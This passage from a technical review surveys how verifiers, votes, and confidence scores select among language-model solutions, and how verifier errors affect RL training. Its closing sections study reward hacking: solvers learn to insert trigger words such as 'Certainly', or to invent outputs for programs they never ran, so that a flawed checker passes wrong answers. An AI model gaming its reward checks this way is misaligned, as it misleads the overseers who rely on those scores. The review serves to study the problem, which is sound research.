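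They also tried ranking the candidates individually by their average verdicts. This did worse than grouping them when each candidate had few verdicts, and also when there were many candidates. Several different solutions that reach the same answer are better evidence for it than a single solution with a good score, but a program can only group solutions whose answers it can compare.

### Comparing candidates side by side

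A verifier judging a single solution has to find any error with nothing to compare the solution against. If it sees two solutions that disagree, at least one is wrong, and the point where they diverge is a good place to look for the error. But a comparison always produces a winner, even when both solutions are bad.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, combined a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons with repeated scoring. Starting with 256 candidates, their method runs the knockout until 16 remain, then has an AI judge score each of those 32 times and returns the one with the highest average. This takes 752 calls to the model, compared with 8,192 for scoring every candidate 32 times and 32,640 for comparing every pair. A full knockout takes only 255 calls, but one bad comparison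 can eliminate the best candidate.

With OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B as both solver and verifier, the method clearly beat majority vote on problems with final answers, and matched or beat the tournament alone. It solved all 30 AIME 2025 problems in each of eight runs, but that test left little room for improvement. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported 97% from the same model with a plain vote over 512 candidates, one problem short of a perfect score.

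Two earlier papers had reached opposite conclusions about which half of the method is better by itself. Mahdavi and colleagues compared the two halves on two sets of competition proofs and found no clear winner, since the better choice changed with the model and the set. The smaller set has 29 problems with 16 proofs each, and only 14 of the problems (48%) have any correct proof. A single problem in that set changes the result by more than 3 percentage points, so the earlier disagreement may have been little more than noise. They also found that extra verdicts stopped helping at about 32 per proof, and that averaging the scores of several judges rarely beat the best judge alone.

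### Combining many weak verifiers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues got much better results from a group of verifiers by weighting them. They collected 33 openly available reward models and AI judges, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Individually, these verifiers were right 43% to 62% of the time on GPQA Diamond. When at least 20 of them agreed, their joint decision was right 91% of the time, compared with 48% when they split evenly.

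The difficulty is finding out which verifiers deserve more weight without an answer key. Weaver, their system, estimates this from how often the verifiers agree. Let p be the base rate, and suppose that verifier i passes a share t_i of correct solutions and a share f_i of wrong ones. If the verifiers make their mistakes independently, the covariance between the pass-or-fail verdicts of verifiers i and j is

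p(1 − p)(t_i − f_i)(t_j − f_j).

The covariance measures how much more often two verifiers pass the same solution than they would if their verdicts were unrelated, and anyone can calculate it from the verdicts alone. Three verifiers are enough to solve for the unknowns. Suppose half of the candidates are correct, and the covariances are 0.06 between verifiers A and B, 0.03 between A and C, and 0.02 between B and C. Then (t_A − f_A)² = 0.06 × 0.03 / (0.02 × 0.25) = 0.36, so if A is better than chance, it passes correct solutions 60 percentage points more often than wrong ones. If A also passes half of all candidates, it passes 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Each pass from A should then multiply the odds that a solution is correct by 4, and each rejection should divide them by 4.

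Weaver fits equations of this kind for all its verifiers at once and multiplies the odds together. Before that, it converts every score to pass or fail and drops verifiers that pass too many or too few solutions to be informative. It still needs a few labels to estimate the base rate. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, used the answers to 1% of the questions, typically five to ten.

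On GPQA Diamond, with 100 candidates from Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver scored 72.1%, compared with 42.9% for a single attempt and 45.5% for majority vote. Coverage was 82.8%, so Weaver closed about 70% of the gap between the vote and coverage. Across all the tests, it improved on the vote by 13.5% and on a plain average of the same verifiers by 17.1%. The plain average therefore did worse than the vote, which needs no verifiers. This fits Mahdavi and colleagues' disappointing results from averaging judges.

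Weaver's weak point is its assumption that verifiers make independent mistakes. If two verifiers accept the same wrong solutions, Weaver treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy and gives both more weight. A small set of labelled solutions could expose this, but five to ten questions are probably too few.

### Reasoning backward from the answer

Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a second model to write the reasoning when given both the problem and an answer. This model can also score candidate solutions. Given the solver's answer, it assigns a probability to each token of the solver's reasoning, and the score is the average log-probability. A candidate therefore scores well if its reasoning is likely, according to the model, given its answer. Part of the training raises the scores of reasoning that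 ended in a correct answer relative to reasoning that ended in a wrong one.

The experiments used a very small solver, Qwen3-0.6B, with 32 candidates per problem. One test was Countdown, in which the solver combines four numbers into an expression that equals a target. The other was GSM8K, a set of school math word problems from Cobbe and colleagues. Korman counted only problems with at least one correct and one wrong candidate, so coverage is 100% throughout.

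| Problems | Majority vote | Backward model |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown, all | 75.3% | 96.9% |
| Countdown, correct answers in the minority | 38.8% | 92.9% |
| GSM8K, all | 75.4% | 76.5% |
| GSM8K, correct answers in the minority | 19.3% | 38.3% |
| GSM8K, correct answers in the majority | 99.7% | 92.7% |

On GSM8K the overall difference is within the margin of error. The backward model corrected the vote on some problems but replaced a right answer with a wrong one on others. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) describes the same trade-off for agents that browse the web, where an AI judge helped most at steps with several plausible actions but could override a correct consensus at other steps.

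The Countdown result looks far better, but a few lines of code could choose perfectly by evaluating each arithmetic expression. Korman also points out that a Countdown answer is a whole expression that reveals much of the solution's structure, whereas a GSM8K answer is one number. A method that relies on information in the answer will have less of it to use when the answer is a single integer.

### Selecting by the solver's own confidence

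The cheapest signal is already present in the solver's output. At every token the model computes a probability for each possible continuation, and these probabilities show how decided it was. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, define *self-certainty* as the average of

−log(V × probability)

over all V tokens in the vocabulary and all positions in the text. It is zero if every continuation is equally likely and grows as the probability concentrates on a few.

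DeepConf, a method from Fu and colleagues, measures a model's confidence at each position by averaging the negative log-probabilities of only the most probable tokens. The result is 1.6 for five tokens at 20% each and 3.7 for one token at 96% and four at 1% each, so a higher number means more confidence. An average over a long solution can hide a short stretch of low confidence, so DeepConf measures confidence over parts of the text, such as the last 2,048 tokens. One version keeps only the most confident 10% of candidates and takes a vote among them, weighting each vote by confidence.

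Here are the results of that version with 512 candidates. HMMT is another mathematics competition, and each test has 30 problems.

| Solver and test | Single attempt | Majority vote | DeepConf |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
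| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

The gains for DeepSeek-8B are large, but the same rule did not improve Qwen3-32B's results and lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on HMMT by 4 points. Keeping 90% of the candidates avoided that loss but mostly gave the same result as the vote. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* reports 43.8% for DeepConf and 43.2% for the vote on a test of web tasks.

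Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, found that confidence can be misleading on hard problems. They looked at programs that GPT-OSS-120B wrote for LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. Over the whole collection, correct programs had higher average confidence than wrong ones. But on problems that the model solved less than 20% of the time, wrong programs had higher average confidence (9.03) than correct ones (8.79).

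The difference between the averages is small, and on such problems ranking by average confidence was no better than chance. The highest scores were a bigger problem, because wrong programs' scores were much more spread out and filled the top of the scale. Yano and colleagues' theory predicts that best-of-N will fail in this situation. When Kong and colleagues took the most self-certain of 64 candidates, accuracy fell below that of a single random attempt in seven of eight combinations of model and test, although in one of them by only a tenth of a point. The worst case was GPT-OSS-20B on HMMT, where accuracy fell from 76.5% to 68.0%. DeepConf's measures also did badly when used this way, but Fu and colleagues' method takes a vote among the confident candidates instead.

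Kong and colleagues suspect that high confidence early in a solution to a hard problem means that the model settled on one approach too soon. They therefore score each solution by the model's confidence near the end minus three times its confidence near the start. Choosing the highest-scoring solution raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 65.7% for a single attempt to 69.7%. On the hardest third of the problems, this method chose a correct solution 17.2% of the time, compared with 13.4% for average confidence. On hard problems, the score ranks a correct program above a wrong one about 61% of the time, which is better than chance but a weak signal.

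Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results with a different measure. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, they had Qwen3-4B generate 32 candidates per problem and chose the one with the lowest median uncertainty near its end.

| Test | Single attempt | Majority vote | Lowest uncertainty | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
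| AIME 2026 | 50.0% | 65.8% | 54.2% | 83.3% |
| HMMT 2026 | 28.5% | 29.5% | 34.8% | 52.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.3% | 44.1% | 47.7% | 79.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 19.0% | 18.2% | 21.5% | 35.0% |

Choosing by low uncertainty beat a single attempt everywhere, but the vote was far better on AIME. On the hardest quarter of the AIME problems, choosing by low uncertainty from 16 candidates still beat a single attempt in all three years tested (10.7% against 5.6% for 2026). So the reversal that Kong and colleagues found doesn't always occur, although a quarter of an AIME is only seven or eight problems. In every row of the table, the accuracy of the selected answers is much closer to that of a single attempt than to coverage.

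### Is the verifier selecting or solving?

A verifier that reads a question and eight candidate answers could ignore the candidates and solve the problem itself. If it is a better solver than the model that wrote them, it will beat the majority vote without having checked anything. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, separates selecting from solving by also running the same verifier on the same questions without the candidates. The *selection increment* is the verifier's accuracy when choosing among the candidates minus its accuracy without them.

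The tests were multiple-choice questions about long videos. Qwen3.5-27B answered each question eight times, and the verifier then watched the video again and picked an answer. On the main test, Video-Holmes, a single attempt scored 55.6% and the majority vote scored 58.9%, while coverage was 78.8%.

| Verifier | Alone | Choosing among eight | Selection increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | 19.3 points |
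| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | 57.3% | 17.6 points |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | 58.6% | 10.9 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | 7.9 points |

The weakest verifier gained the most from seeing candidates but still scored 7 points below the vote. GPT-5.6 Sol gained the least and was the only verifier to beat the vote.

In the first row, Phi-3.5-Vision chose correct answers much more often than it found them, but this does not prove that checking is easier than solving. A program that returned the most common candidate without using the video would score 58.9%, which is 26 points above Phi's unaided accuracy. The candidates therefore contain information about the answer even if nobody checks them. On another test, TempCompass, one verifier agreed with the most common candidate on 95% of the questions.

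A verifier that beats both the vote and its own accuracy without the candidates would be better evidence of checking. GPT-5.6 Sol did so on Video-Holmes, but verifiers sometimes choose an answer that none of the candidates gave. When only choices from among the candidates count, its lead over the vote is no longer statistically reliable. On TempCompass it scored 88.5%, more than 9 points above the vote, but it scored about 87.3% without candidates, so only about 1 point of that lead came from selecting. Meta's own Muse Spark 1.1 did slightly worse with the candidates than without them, so it would make more sense there to let it answer the questions directly.

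These results give little support to the idea that checking is much easier than solving, at least for questions about videos, perhaps because both depend on locating the same few seconds of footage. Mathematics may well be different. A proposed root of an equation is easy to substitute back in, and Shi and Jin observed Heimdall making checks of this kind. But we can't tell from Heimdall's 83.3% on AIME alone how much of the gain came from checking, because a verifier can also solve the problem afresh and compare the two answers. Checking was also sometimes hard when solving was easy. Heimdall misjudged 17 of the 64 solutions to one problem that the solver got right 67% of the time.

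### Problems without short answers

Almost all of these experiments use problems with a short answer that the experimenters already know. Voting, grouping candidates by answer, and solving the problem afresh all require short answers to compare. Candidate proofs all end in the same statement, so a vote over their conclusions would be useless. The experiments also score candidates without checking their reasoning, which is what matters in a proof.

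Mahdavi and colleagues mostly used final-answer problems because they give faster feedback and because detecting differences between proof-selection methods takes many expert-graded proofs. They also tried their combined method on one proof problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which they chose because it was at the limit of the solver's ability. The combined method selected a correct proof half of the time, while the tournament alone never did. This result is promising but comes from a single problem.

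Choosing by confidence has brought modest gains on other tasks that lack short answers but can be scored automatically. Kong and colleagues' score raised the share of software issues that a GPT-OSS-120B agent resolved from 23.0% to 26.9%, with 32 candidates for each large edit. Giannone and colleagues had a model turn pictures of mechanical parts into design files and measured the overlap between the resulting shape and the true one on a scale from 0 to 1. An average attempt scored 0.41, the most confident of up to 128 scored 0.45, and the best of 128 scored 0.83. On difficult medical questions, where a good reply must cover many points on an expert's checklist, picking the most confident reply did 1.5% worse than taking a single attempt.

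## Experiments on spending more compute on solving and on checking

Researchers can use extra compute to generate more candidate solutions, collect more verdicts on each candidate, or allow longer reasoning in each attempt or verdict. They have plotted accuracy against the number of candidates and the number of verdicts, but there is less evidence on longer reasoning.

### More candidates

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled up to 10,000 solutions per problem. On 128 problems from MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. The researchers also tested three ways of picking one answer per problem: a majority vote, a trained scorer, and a vote weighted by the scorer's ratings. All three levelled off at around 100 samples. Between 100 and 10,000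 samples, the accuracy of the method that improved most rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Brown and colleagues read 105 of the same model's correct solutions to school word problems to check whether the rare correct answers were lucky guesses, which no verifier could have recognised. Over 90% had valid reasoning, and this held even for problems the model seldom solved. A better verifier would therefore have had valid reasoning to detect, whereas a vote, as Bay and Yearick note, can only choose the most common answer.

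Where tests could do the choosing, the extra samples paid off. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. (The tests weren't quite exact. For 11.3% of the issues, they gave inconsistent results on the same program.)

### Why coverage follows a power law

Brown and colleagues found that coverage c after k samples often fits the curve

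c ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b)),

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the test. When coverage is high, this means that the share of unsolved problems shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−b). In the MATH example it fell from 17.1% to 1.6% while the number of samples grew a hundredfold, so b is about one half.

This is puzzling, because the chance of failing k times on a problem with success rate p is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace the difference to the mix of problems. If the success rates in a test are spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging (1 − p)^k over them gives 1/(k + 1), so 9% of the problems are still unsolved after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. A problem with a success rate of 50% has a 0.1% chance of still being unsolved after ten attempts.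 The easy problems are soon solved, and the average then depends on the few with tiny success rates.

If the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls as k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues prove this and, under mild conditions, the converse. When b is one half, the density grows without limit as p approaches zero, so very hard problems are common. If every problem had a success rate of at least 5%, the unsolved share would fall exponentially instead of following a power law.

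Such a curve predicts coverage at larger sample counts fairly well, but not the accuracy of a system that relies on an imperfect verifier. Iyengar fitted power laws to 32 samples per problem and extrapolated to 8,192. The coverage forecasts were off by 2.6 percentage points on average. With a simulated verifier that accepted about 10% of wrong solutions, the accuracy forecasts were off by 7.6 points, because the fitted curve kept rising after the real one had flattened. A formula that included the verifier's error rates was off by 1.9 points.

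### Two hundred candidates with fifty verdicts each

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) used a better verifier and far more compute. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 candidate solutions per question and judged each one up to 50 times. For each verdict, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, then checked that version for errors. If the top candidates scored within 5% of one another and gave different answers, the model also compared each pair 100 times.

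| Test | Majority vote | Verifier | Coverage | Selection shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 problems) | 26.7% | 53.3% | 73.3% | 20 points |
| MATH (500) | 92.0% | 93.4% | 99.0% | 6 points |
| Competition mathematics (71) | 66.2% | 83.1% | 93.0% | 10 points |
| Harder exercises, AMPS (85) | 70.6% | 77.7% | 91.8% | 14 points |
| Olympiad questions (44) | 25.0% | 22.7% | 45.5% | 23 points |
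| Truth-teller puzzles (49) | 75.5% | 91.8% | 100% | 8 points |
| Zebra puzzles (46) | 50.0% | 67.4% | 97.8% | 30 points |
| Spatial puzzles (45) | 33.3% | 46.7% | 95.6% | 49 points |

On one AIME problem, the verifier gave its highest score to a correct answer that a majority vote would have missed. Only one of the 200 candidates reached the correct answer, 601, while 124 answered 1. The verifier passed the correct solution in 98% of its verdicts, compared with 36% for the solutions that answered 1 and 76% for the best-scoring wrong answer.

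On MATH, the whole gain came from the pairwise comparisons. Without them the verifier solved 457 problems, three fewer than the vote, and with them it solved 467. The results come from a single run, so they are least reliable for the 15 AIME problems.

The cost discourages running the experiment more than once. At about 13,000 tokens per verdict, 10,000 verdicts on one AIME question use 130 million tokens, or about $650 at the prices of the time. Dropping weak candidates after ten verdicts would reduce this to about $200, and using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the verifier would reduce it to $12. But with Flash as the verifier, the system solved only 456 of the MATH problems, again fewer than the vote.

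### Does a larger pool make checking easier?

Zhao and colleagues report that selection accuracy rose with the number of candidates, even though each additional wrong candidate gives the verifier another chance to make a mistake. They kept the number of verdicts per candidate fixed and counted only questions with at least one correct candidate, so that rising coverage would not improve the score by itself. They call this effect *implicit scaling* and attribute it to the quality of the writing, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution argued so clearly that the verifier scores it near the top.

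To reduce noise, they left out questions that the vote over 200 candidates got right and those where 50 random candidates would almost certainly all be correct or all be incorrect. The finding therefore describes a selected group of questions, all of which the vote got wrong.

The ROC curve already allows for such an effect. The two imaginary judges from the theory differ only in how they score their very best candidates. When at least one candidate is correct, best-of-N with Judge A picks a correct one 66% of the time from 100 candidates and 83% of the time from 1,000. With Judge B, the rate falls from 25% to 16%.

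Experiments have found both patterns. Cobbe and colleagues' scorer did worse with very large pools, and Brown and colleagues' scorer gained almost nothing from them. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that extra checking by GPT-OSS-20B soon stopped helping on LiveCodeBench, whatever the pool size, and that a large shortfall remained on the HMMT competition. In contrast, *FineVerify* (2026) reports better results with GPT-5-mini, which answered questions by searching the web. A single attempt was right 45.0% of the time, but when the pool held a correct answer, the verifier found one 80.3% of the time. Part of that difference arises because the second figure excludes pools without a correct answer, which tend to belong to the hardest questions.

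Implicit scaling is therefore best treated as a property of some verifiers on some tests. Even in Zhao and colleagues' results, the verifier failed to pick a correct candidate on about half of the spatial puzzles that had one.

### More verdicts per candidate

Zhao and colleagues collected candidate solutions that had been hard to judge in their experiments and tested other models on them. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview rejected 68.8% of the wrong solutions with a single verdict and 79.4% with a majority of five. Taking a majority lowered the rate from 31.0% to 30.0% for GPT-4o and from 22.5% to 17.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As the theory predicts, repetition strengthened whichever verdict each judge already tended to give. The models date from 2024 and the cases were deliberately difficult, so these rates are weak evidence of how well current judges perform.

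How much extra verdicts help depends on the problems as well as the judges. Iyengar took verdicts from a pool of eight AI judges and compared judging each candidate answer by one verdict with judging it by the majority of nine. On GPQA, the extra verdicts raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points with 4 candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. On MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges, they changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

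The level at which accuracy flattens also depends on how the verdicts are combined. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* reports that, with 128 candidates on HMMT, peak accuracy was 8 percentage points higher with one comparison method, SCORPIO, than with another, PPT.

### Longer reasoning

A model can also spend more compute on a single attempt by reasoning for longer. According to OpenAI, o1-preview solved 7 of the 15 AIME problems in one attempt. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 1 in one attempt, and 8 with 200 candidates and thousands of verdicts per problem. But the two models differ in more than how long they reason, and Zhao and colleagues got a much lower AIME score from o1-preview when they ran it themselves.

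Longer reasoning seems to help judges too. Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 44.5% of the wrong solutions in the hard collection, and the version trained to think at length rejected 56.5%. When shown a correct and a wrong solution side by side, Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the correct one 58% of the time, and the thinking version did so 80% of the time.

The rewriting step comes closest to a test within one model. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged AIME solutions without first rewriting them, it rejected 11% of the correct ones and accepted 12% of the wrong ones. With rewriting, both rates fell to 7%. However, this test used only 120 solutions to six problems, and the improvement on MATH was only 1 or 2 points. Rewriting also changes both what the judge reads and how much it writes. None of these comparisons increases the length step by step with everything else fixed, so they don't show where the benefit would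 level off.

### Dividing a budget between solving and checking

Comparing a verifier with a vote over the same number of candidates flatters the verifier, because it leaves out the cost of the verdicts. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, counted both. If a verdict is λ times as long as a solution, then S solutions with V verdicts each cost as much as

S × (1 + λV)

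solutions without verdicts. They allowed 1,024 tokens per solution and 2,048 per verdict for their trained verifiers, so λ was 2, and one candidate with 32 verdicts cost as much as 65 candidates.

On MATH, the verifier matched the vote with a quarter as many candidate solutions. But when the compute spent on verdicts was included, the verifier needed eight times as much compute as the vote to match it. The same pattern appeared with other solvers and tests.

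| Solver and test | Extra compute to match the vote | Gain over the vote at a larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times | 3.8%, for 128 times the compute |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | nearly double, for 256 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4%, for 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7%, for 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5%, for 16 times |

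In the first row, the vote levelled off at about 128 solutions. Eight times that is the compute for about 1,000 solutions, or roughly a million tokens per problem at the maximum lengths. Below that budget, these models do better when all the compute goes to generating candidates for a vote. Above it, more votes don't help, and only the verifier can improve results. The verifier helps most on hard problems, with a relative gain of up to 30% on the most difficult level of MATH. The trade-off remained for QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length, although the verifier caught up sooner.

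Singhi and colleagues also looked for the best way to split compute between solutions and verdicts when a verifier is used. The best number of solutions grew as C^0.57, where C is the total compute, and the best number of verdicts per solution grew as C^0.39. With 100 times as much compute, the best split should therefore have about 14 times as many solutions and 6 times as many verdicts on each.

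Iyengar argues against relying on any fixed rule for splitting compute between solving and checking. He proposes instead to sample a few dozen solutions to problems with known answers, measure the solver's success rates and the verifier's errors, and calculate which split should do best. Across the tests, the best version of this procedure came within 0.7 points of the best split in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short on at least one test. When a verdict took as much compute as a solution, one verdict per candidate was nearly ideal on MATH-500 but fell 2.6 points short on GPQA. Nine verdicts per candidate fell 1.7 points short on MATH-500 and 3.8 on GPQA.

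For software agents with very small budgets, the best way to use an AI verifier depended on the number of attempts. An agent with one attempt per issue resolved 32.5% of issues. Requiring the verifier to pass the patch at a cut-off of 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the agent had nothing else to submit when the verifier rejected a correct patch. The calculated plan used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient cut-off for two, and a stricter cut-off for four or more.

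### One budget in tokens

A system can use 64 verdicts to check 64 candidates once each or 8 candidates eight times each. The token counts below use Singhi and colleagues' maximum lengths, and the error rates are Iyengar's for MATH-500. A single verdict accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, and a majority vote of nine verdicts accepted 95.5% and 53.4%. This comparison uses the nine-verdict rates as an approximation for eight verdicts and assumes that the system submits a random accepted candidate.

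| | 64 candidates, 1 verdict each | 8 candidates, 8 verdicts each |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for solutions | 65,536 | 8,192 |
| Tokens for verdicts | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| Total | 196,608 | 139,264 |
| Solver right 20% of the time: coverage | 100% | 83% |
| Submitted answer is correct | 31% | 31% |
| Solver right 1% of the time: coverage | 47% | 8% |
| Submitted answer is correct | 1.8% | 1.8% |

The second plan does equally well with 29% fewer tokens, but both plans use more tokens than they need. At a success rate of 20%, taking the first accepted candidate also gives 31%, after an average of 1.7 candidates and about 5,200 tokens. With an exact check, the larger pool would do far better on the harder problem, at 47% against 8% for the smaller pool, but this judge passes too many wrong answers for the larger pool to matter.

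A cut-off stricter than a majority, such as requiring all eight verdicts to be passes, would make better use of the second plan's checks. The result also differs on other problems. On GPQA, using nine verdicts instead of one led to the acceptance of a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones, which raises the odds that an accepted answer is correct by about 40%.

### From no filter to a perfect one

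In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of the verifier directly. They chose 28 programming problems from LiveCodeBench that Qwen3-8B sometimes solved, but less than 70% of the time. They compared seven filters. One accepted every program, three rejected about 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs, and the other three used the public tests, the private tests, and both together. The combined set, about 40 tests per problem, also defined which programs were correct.

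Each method submitted eight programs per problem and was scored on the share of its filter-passing programs that were correct. Three methods relied on the tests: plain sampling, a vote among programs that behave alike, and repeated revision of the prompt using test results. All three got worse as the filter weakened. More samples helped plain sampling mainly when the filter was strong.

The fourth method, self-play, uses its compute for training instead. For each target problem, one copy of the model generates related practice problems with reference programs, and another copy trains on them. The reward comes from running the programs, so training never uses the target problem's tests. Self-play scored highest with every filter, and its score barely changed as the filter weakened. With no filter, it improved the score by 35 percentage points.

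The gains disappeared on the nine problems that Qwen3-8B solved at most 10% of the time. With the strongest filters, plain sampling did slightly better there, because an exact check can still find a rare correct program. Training can replace some of a verifier's work on problems the solver already solves fairly often, but people need verifiers most on the problems it rarely solves.

### Which curves levelled off

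| Curve | Level reached | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues: votes and scorers, Llama-3-8B on MATH | about 41% for the method that improved most, flat from 100 candidates | Selection (coverage 98%) |
| Zhao and colleagues: vote, AIME 2024 | 20–27%, flat from about 50 candidates | Selection (coverage 73% at 200) |
| Zhao and colleagues: verifier, AIME 2024 | 53% at 200 candidates, not yet flat | Both |
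| Iyengar: AI judges, MATH-500 | about 81%, with no gain from more verdicts | Selection |
| Iyengar: public tests, CodeContests | 15% at the largest budget, still rising | Coverage |
| Brown and colleagues: Pythia models, CodeContests | 0% after 10,000 candidates | Coverage |
| Yoshiyama and colleagues: self-play on the nine hardest problems | almost no gain | Coverage |

In the MATH-500 row, the selector was clearly the cause, because a better one, Weaver's combined score, reached 86% to 93% on the same pool of candidates. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, a better verifier could have added little, because the public tests rarely passed a wrong program and each of the three solvers left most of the problems unsolved across all its attempts.

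## Experiments in which the checker trains the solver

When a verifier only selects among a solver's solutions, the solver doesn't change, so persuasive wrong solutions don't become more common. In training, developers use the verifier's scores as rewards and adjust the solver to earn higher ones. Solutions that the verifier passes then become more common, whether or not they are correct. Suppose one solution in 10,000 contains a mistake that always earns full marks. A sample of 100 solutions has about a 1% chance of including one. If training doubles the frequency of such solutions thirteen times, they make up 82% of the solver's output. A false-acceptance rate measured before training may therefore be a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

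### One training step

Many of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a close relative. In each training step, as described in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), the solver writes several solutions to the same problem, and the verifier scores each one. The software then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation to get each solution's *advantage*. It then adjusts the solver to make solutions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

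If the verifier passes one solution out of four, that solution has an advantage of +1.73 and the other three have −0.58 each. If the verifier also passes a wrong solution, both accepted solutions have an advantage of +1, so the training step reinforces the mistake as strongly as the correct solution. If it passes all four or none, every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from that problem. This method therefore can't teach a solver to solve a problem it never gets right.

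### Random errors

Suppose that a verifier's errors strike at random, with a and r again the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates. On average, the advantage of a correct solution exceeds that of a wrong one by

(1 − a − r) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Correct solutions gain ground as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1. At exactly 1 the verdicts carry no information, and above 1 training makes the solver worse. Rad and colleagues flipped verdicts at random while training a small model to write Python programs, and found the same boundary. Their theory also predicts that below the boundary errors only slow the solver down, and that with enough training it ends up as accurate as it would with an exact check.

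A judge's errors do much more harm in selecting solutions than in training. The judge from the theory section, with error rates of 5% each, scores 0.9 out of a possible 1 on the quantity 1 − a − r, but if 1% of the candidate solutions are correct, only 16% of those it passes are correct. Training averages over thousands of verdicts, so random errors largely cancel out, whereas someone selecting a solution has to rely on the verdicts for that one solution.

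In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors in training and concluded that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, the solver reached 20.8% accuracy when the verifier made no errors. With 1 − a − r held at 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances. Under the formula, false acceptances may do more harm because, when nearly all solutions are wrong, frequent false acceptances make the rewards more variable, which increases σ and shrinks the advantage of the correct solutions.

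In practice, training can fail before errors reach the boundary. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on a share of the questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% when none were reversed. At 50% it learned nothing, as the theory predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the theory predicts only slower learning. Limited training time, and the penalties that developers often add to keep a solver close to its starting point, can also turn slower learning into a permanent loss.

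### Errors that the solver can learn to trigger

Many of the mistakes real verifiers make are systematic, such as favoring a certain phrase or format. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added mistakes of this kind to an exact checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained small models with the faulty checker and tracked the models' true accuracy.

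One version of the checker passed any answer that contained the word "Certainly", and another passed any answer that contained "python". Gupta and Joshi report that the solver finished at 85.6% accuracy with the exact checker, levelled off at 64.3% with "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% with "python". The models trained on "Certainly" mostly put the word at the start of otherwise normal reasoning. The models trained on "python" wrote a program they couldn't run and then made up its output. This habit, rather than the word itself, kept them from getting the sum right.

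Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. The outcome depended mainly on how often the solver used the phrase before training and on whether solutions containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases led to collapse if they went with worse solutions and to a plateau if they went with better ones. Rare phrases that went with worse solutions usually disappeared before they could do harm.

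The initial false-acceptance rate didn't predict these outcomes. With a checker that accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the true sum, training levelled off. A stricter checker that accepted only those on one side passed fewer wrong answers at the start but did more damage, apparently because it pushed the solver towards consistently guessing too high or too low.

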